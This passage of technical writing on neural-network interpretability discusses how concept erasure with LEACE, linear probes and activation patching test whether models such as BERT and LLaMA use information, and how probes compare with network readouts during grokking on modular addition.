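Unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove that the network never uses the information. BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. Later layers may also rebuild the removed information. When the team removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below their normal accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points below when the removal was from a layer in the second half of the network.

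Later layers can recover the removed information in several ways. The edit skipped the special tokens that BERT adds to each text, so they could still read the information from those tokens. They could also infer a lot about a word's part of speech from its identity. And a nonlinear copy can survive in the edited features. If a layer stores a concept as the product of two features, as in XOR, the class means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing and the next layer can still compute the product.

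The same ambiguity affects comparisons between layers. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Yet linear probes find parts of speech most easily in earlier layers. BERT may make little use of this information early on, or it may use it but recover from its loss.

To stop later layers from rebuilding a concept, the researchers also erased it at every layer. They applied LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited features to the second, fitted LEACE again, and so on through the last layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, removing parts of speech this way raised the loss on new text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is much better evidence that the network uses the concept than a test on a single layer.

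Large effects can also mislead. Removing part-of-speech information from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia raised its loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing that information alone shouldn't make the model worse than this predictor. The edited features were probably unlike any that the later layers received in training.

Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model keeps its accuracy while a researcher suppresses a property, the model does not need that property for the task. This is right if the suppression is complete, but a network can use information that it does not need. If it has two sources of the same information, it can rely on both when both are available and still manage if it loses either one.

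Replacing information is often a better test of whether a network uses it than removing it. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, trained networks on synthetic functions with known intermediate steps. They used ridge probes to check whether each intermediate value was decodable from the hidden layers. Then they took the part of the activations that should hold such a value for one input, copied it into the network's computation for another input, and checked whether the output changed to the value the function gives. If the function is $(x_1+x_2)\,x_3$, copying in a sum of 5 where $x_3$ is 2 should give 10. Both decodability and agreement with these expected outputs were higher in their proposed architecture than in ordinary networks.

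### Features that improve before the readout

A probe can be much more accurate than the network itself, even at the last hidden layer, after which there are no more nonlinear layers. One example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later. A standard task for studying grokking is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. With $p = 31$, 20 + 15 gives 4.

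In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on 768 of the 961 possible pairs for $p = 31$. At regular checkpoints, they solved exactly for a ridge probe on the hidden features of the training pairs and scored it on the other 193 pairs. The probe had the same form as the network's readout and never affected training.

Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Their accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to 92–98%. The ridge probe's recorded accuracy first reached 90% at update 6,500 in all 20 runs, while the networks' own readouts first reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665. Over the same period, the share of the features' variance that depends only on the correct answer rose from about 2% to 12%.

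At update 6,500, the probe could get accurate answers to modular addition from the network's features, but the network's own answers took at least another 3,100 updates to reach the same accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the probe would have concluded too early that the network had more or less learned the task. How much earlier the probe reaches that accuracy depends on its penalty, λ. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used the same λ per example throughout and did not rescale the features, and they note that the result does not distinguish a change in the features' directions from a change in their scale.

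In transformers, the order was reversed. In all ten one-block transformers that the team trained with $p = 113$, the ridge probe reached 50% accuracy later than the network's own readout, by a median of 1,200 updates. The correct answer can be written as a combination of waves with 56 different frequencies. The ridge targets weight all of these equally, but the transformers' features carried only 7 to 13 of them when the networks reached 50%. When the team restricted the probe to the eight frequencies that were strongest on the training pairs, it led the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. Restricting the network's own scores in the same way gave them about the same lead over the unrestricted scores, which suggests that the restriction helped by removing memorised patterns. An exact ridge solution can therefore underestimate what a network's features support, and can even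 do worse than the network's own readout.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) compared features and readouts across three grokking tasks. They fitted regularised linear probes during training, but their main measure of the features was the critical dimension, the smallest number of dimensions to which the features can be randomly projected while the classes usually stay linearly separable. A lower value means more robust separation. Depending on the task and architecture, 20–80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training inputs, and 5–50% on test inputs, happened before test accuracy began to rise. During this delay, changes to the readout favoured the training examples.

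A network's features can get worse during the delay before its test accuracy rises. Chou and colleagues also examined an earlier example of grokking on handwritten digits, which used unusually large initial weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available training images. Probe accuracy fell before the network's test accuracy rose, and the critical dimension increased, so training was making the features worse. With ordinary initial weights and more data, both the delay and the decline in the features disappeared.

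Comparing the probe's accuracy with the network's own at the same checkpoint can help locate a problem. If the probe does much better on held-out examples, the features already support the task and the problem is in the readout. If both do badly, the features may be poor, or the probe may have the wrong penalty or too little data. If the probe does worse than the readout, as in the transformers, its score underestimates how well a linear predictor could do from that layer.
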